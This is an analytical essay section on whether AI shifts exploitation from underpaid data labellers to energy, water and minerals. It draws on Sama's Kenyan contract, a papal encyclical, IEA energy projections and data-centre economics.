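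In 2023 *Time* magazine published details of a contract under which OpenAI paid the firm Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling abusive text. Sama's Kenyan workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, and Sama said the rest covered its other costs. The legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time, so the pay was not unusual for the city. People who judge fairness by the market rate might therefore see nothing wrong with it, but those who think exploitation means profiting from people's weak position would object that graduates accepted harrowing work for lack of better jobs.

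Doubling every data labeller's pay would have cost at most 1% of what the largest technology companies invested in 2025. Data labelling and similar work is worth nearly $4bn, according to the National Catholic Register, while those companies invested more than $400bn. The obstacle is competition between contractors, since one that doubled its pay alone could lose the work to a firm in another country.

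The encyclical refers to "millions of people" who do such unseen work. At $2 an hour, $4bn would pay for 2bn hours, or about a million full-time jobs, and contractors keep a good part of the money. So the millions must include many part-time workers, or social media moderators who would have their jobs without AI. Conditions vary widely. Hiruy Gebreegziabher, who studies modern slavery, told the Register that most of the work is technically consensual, but also described African workers whom traffickers took to Asia and forced to do digital work.

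AI companies increasingly want lawyers, doctors and programmers to check their systems' work. Mercor, which recruits such people, said in 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. Few would call these workers exploited, but they are training AI systems to do the work they do for a living.

### The critics' case

Pope Leo XIV's argument in the encyclical is mainly moral. He writes that "nothing in the world of AI is immaterial or magical" and that efficiency does not excuse benefits that depend on hidden exploitation. He apologises for how slowly the Church condemned slavery, and warns that the Church should not have to ask for pardon again for ignoring slavery's modern forms. He also thinks companies extract health records and other data from poor regions much as colonial powers took minerals. He proposes open supply chains and a duty on companies to check for forced labour.

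The encyclical's argument does not depend on how many people are forced to work, because forcing even a few is wrong. But it uses the language of servitude for both badly paid labellers and victims of trafficking, whose situations call for different remedies. It also says little about how much AI adds to existing exploitation. Its best point about where exploitation moves is that rich countries automate quickly while large parts of the world keep underpaid workers alongside partial technology.

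Lohmann (2026), in *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology*, argues that the AI industry's "ongoing grabs of energy, water, minerals and unpaid work" result from the tension between what Marx called living labour, the work people do now, and dead labour, the past work stored in machines. He also dismisses as propaganda the idea that companies could reach artificial general intelligence by building ever larger systems. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) similarly describes AI as an extractive industry that takes minerals, cheap labour and personal data.

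Lohmann is right that the industry still depends on living labour, but the amount it needs can change. AI agents' rapid progress on paid freelance projects also makes his dismissal of more general AI harder to accept. If machines needed fewer and fewer people, they would still use energy and minerals, but the tension with living labour would explain less of that use.

### Jobs, efficiency and savings elsewhere

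Defenders of data centres point to the gains for host communities. A study described on Webull, an investment platform, found that local employment rose by 0.9% in the first three years after a data centre opened and by 3.5% in the longer run. Rural counties gained little, because a data centre usually has fewer than 100 permanent staff and hires contractors from elsewhere. Tax revenue can matter more than jobs. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, data centres provide more than a third of the county's general revenue. Mining can also benefit the countries where it takes place, and copper earns Chile about half of its export income. At Rubaya, however, much of the benefit from mining goes to armed men.

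Engineers have also made AI much more efficient. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently. If people replaced every ordinary internet search with a simple chatbot query, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year. Yet total use keeps growing, because:

energy used = number of tasks × energy per task

If the energy per task fell to a tenth in 2025 while electricity use at AI data centres rose by half, the number of tasks must have grown about fifteenfold, counting a long task as many short ones. This is Jevons' paradox again, now usually called the rebound effect, and here it cancelled the whole saving. Part of the growth came from new uses such as making videos and running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

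Cleaner electricity would reduce both carbon emissions and water use, since air-cooled data centres running on wind power need almost no water. The IEA still expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350m tonnes in 2035, or 2% of emissions from the world's electricity supply.

The IEA estimates that AI could also save 13 exajoules of energy in factories, buildings and transport by 2035, or 3% of the energy the world's consumers use, if companies overcome the obstacles to adopting it. That is about four times the electricity data centres are expected to use in 2030. But the IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which could cancel the saving. Both figures are projections, and the IEA thinks energy policy will matter much more than either effect.

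AI can't yet have saved much of the electricity that offices use, because most office workers still have their jobs and their offices are still lit.

### Did exploitation shift, or did it grow?

AI has so far increased both labour exploitation and resource use, rather than shifting exploitation from one to the other. It has added some low-paid labelling and some demand for minerals, and its use of electricity has risen quickly. It has not yet freed many badly exploited workers, because the people it seems to have displaced so far include young American programmers and customer service staff, who earned many times what a Kenyan labeller does.

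A rough count of hours can test the strong claim that AI only moves work around. If chatbots save 100m office workers 3% of their time, as Danish workers reported, they save about 6bn hours a year. Labelling data took at most 2bn hours. Building data centres took about another 4bn, if two-fifths of the $400bn that technology companies invested in 2025 paid for work at an average of $40 an hour. On these guesses, AI had not clearly saved any labour by 2025. The balance should improve, because data centres last for years and AI can now do far more. Most of the people who built the data centres were well-paid electricians, engineers and factory staff.

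Unlike the cotton planters, who had no machine for picking, AI companies can use AI to do simple labelling, so in future low-paid data work could shrink while electricity use keeps rising. That would fit the claim that automation moves the burden from labour to resources, but the labellers might not be better off. When Sama ended its work for OpenAI early in 2022, most of the roughly three dozen people on the project moved to lower-paid tasks, and others lost their jobs.

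Whether the growing use of water, land and electricity wrongs anyone depends largely on whether the people nearby can refuse it. In the first three months of 2026, local campaigns in the United States led developers to cancel 20 data centres worth $41bn, according to the Water Foundation. People in Rubaya cannot refuse the mines there.
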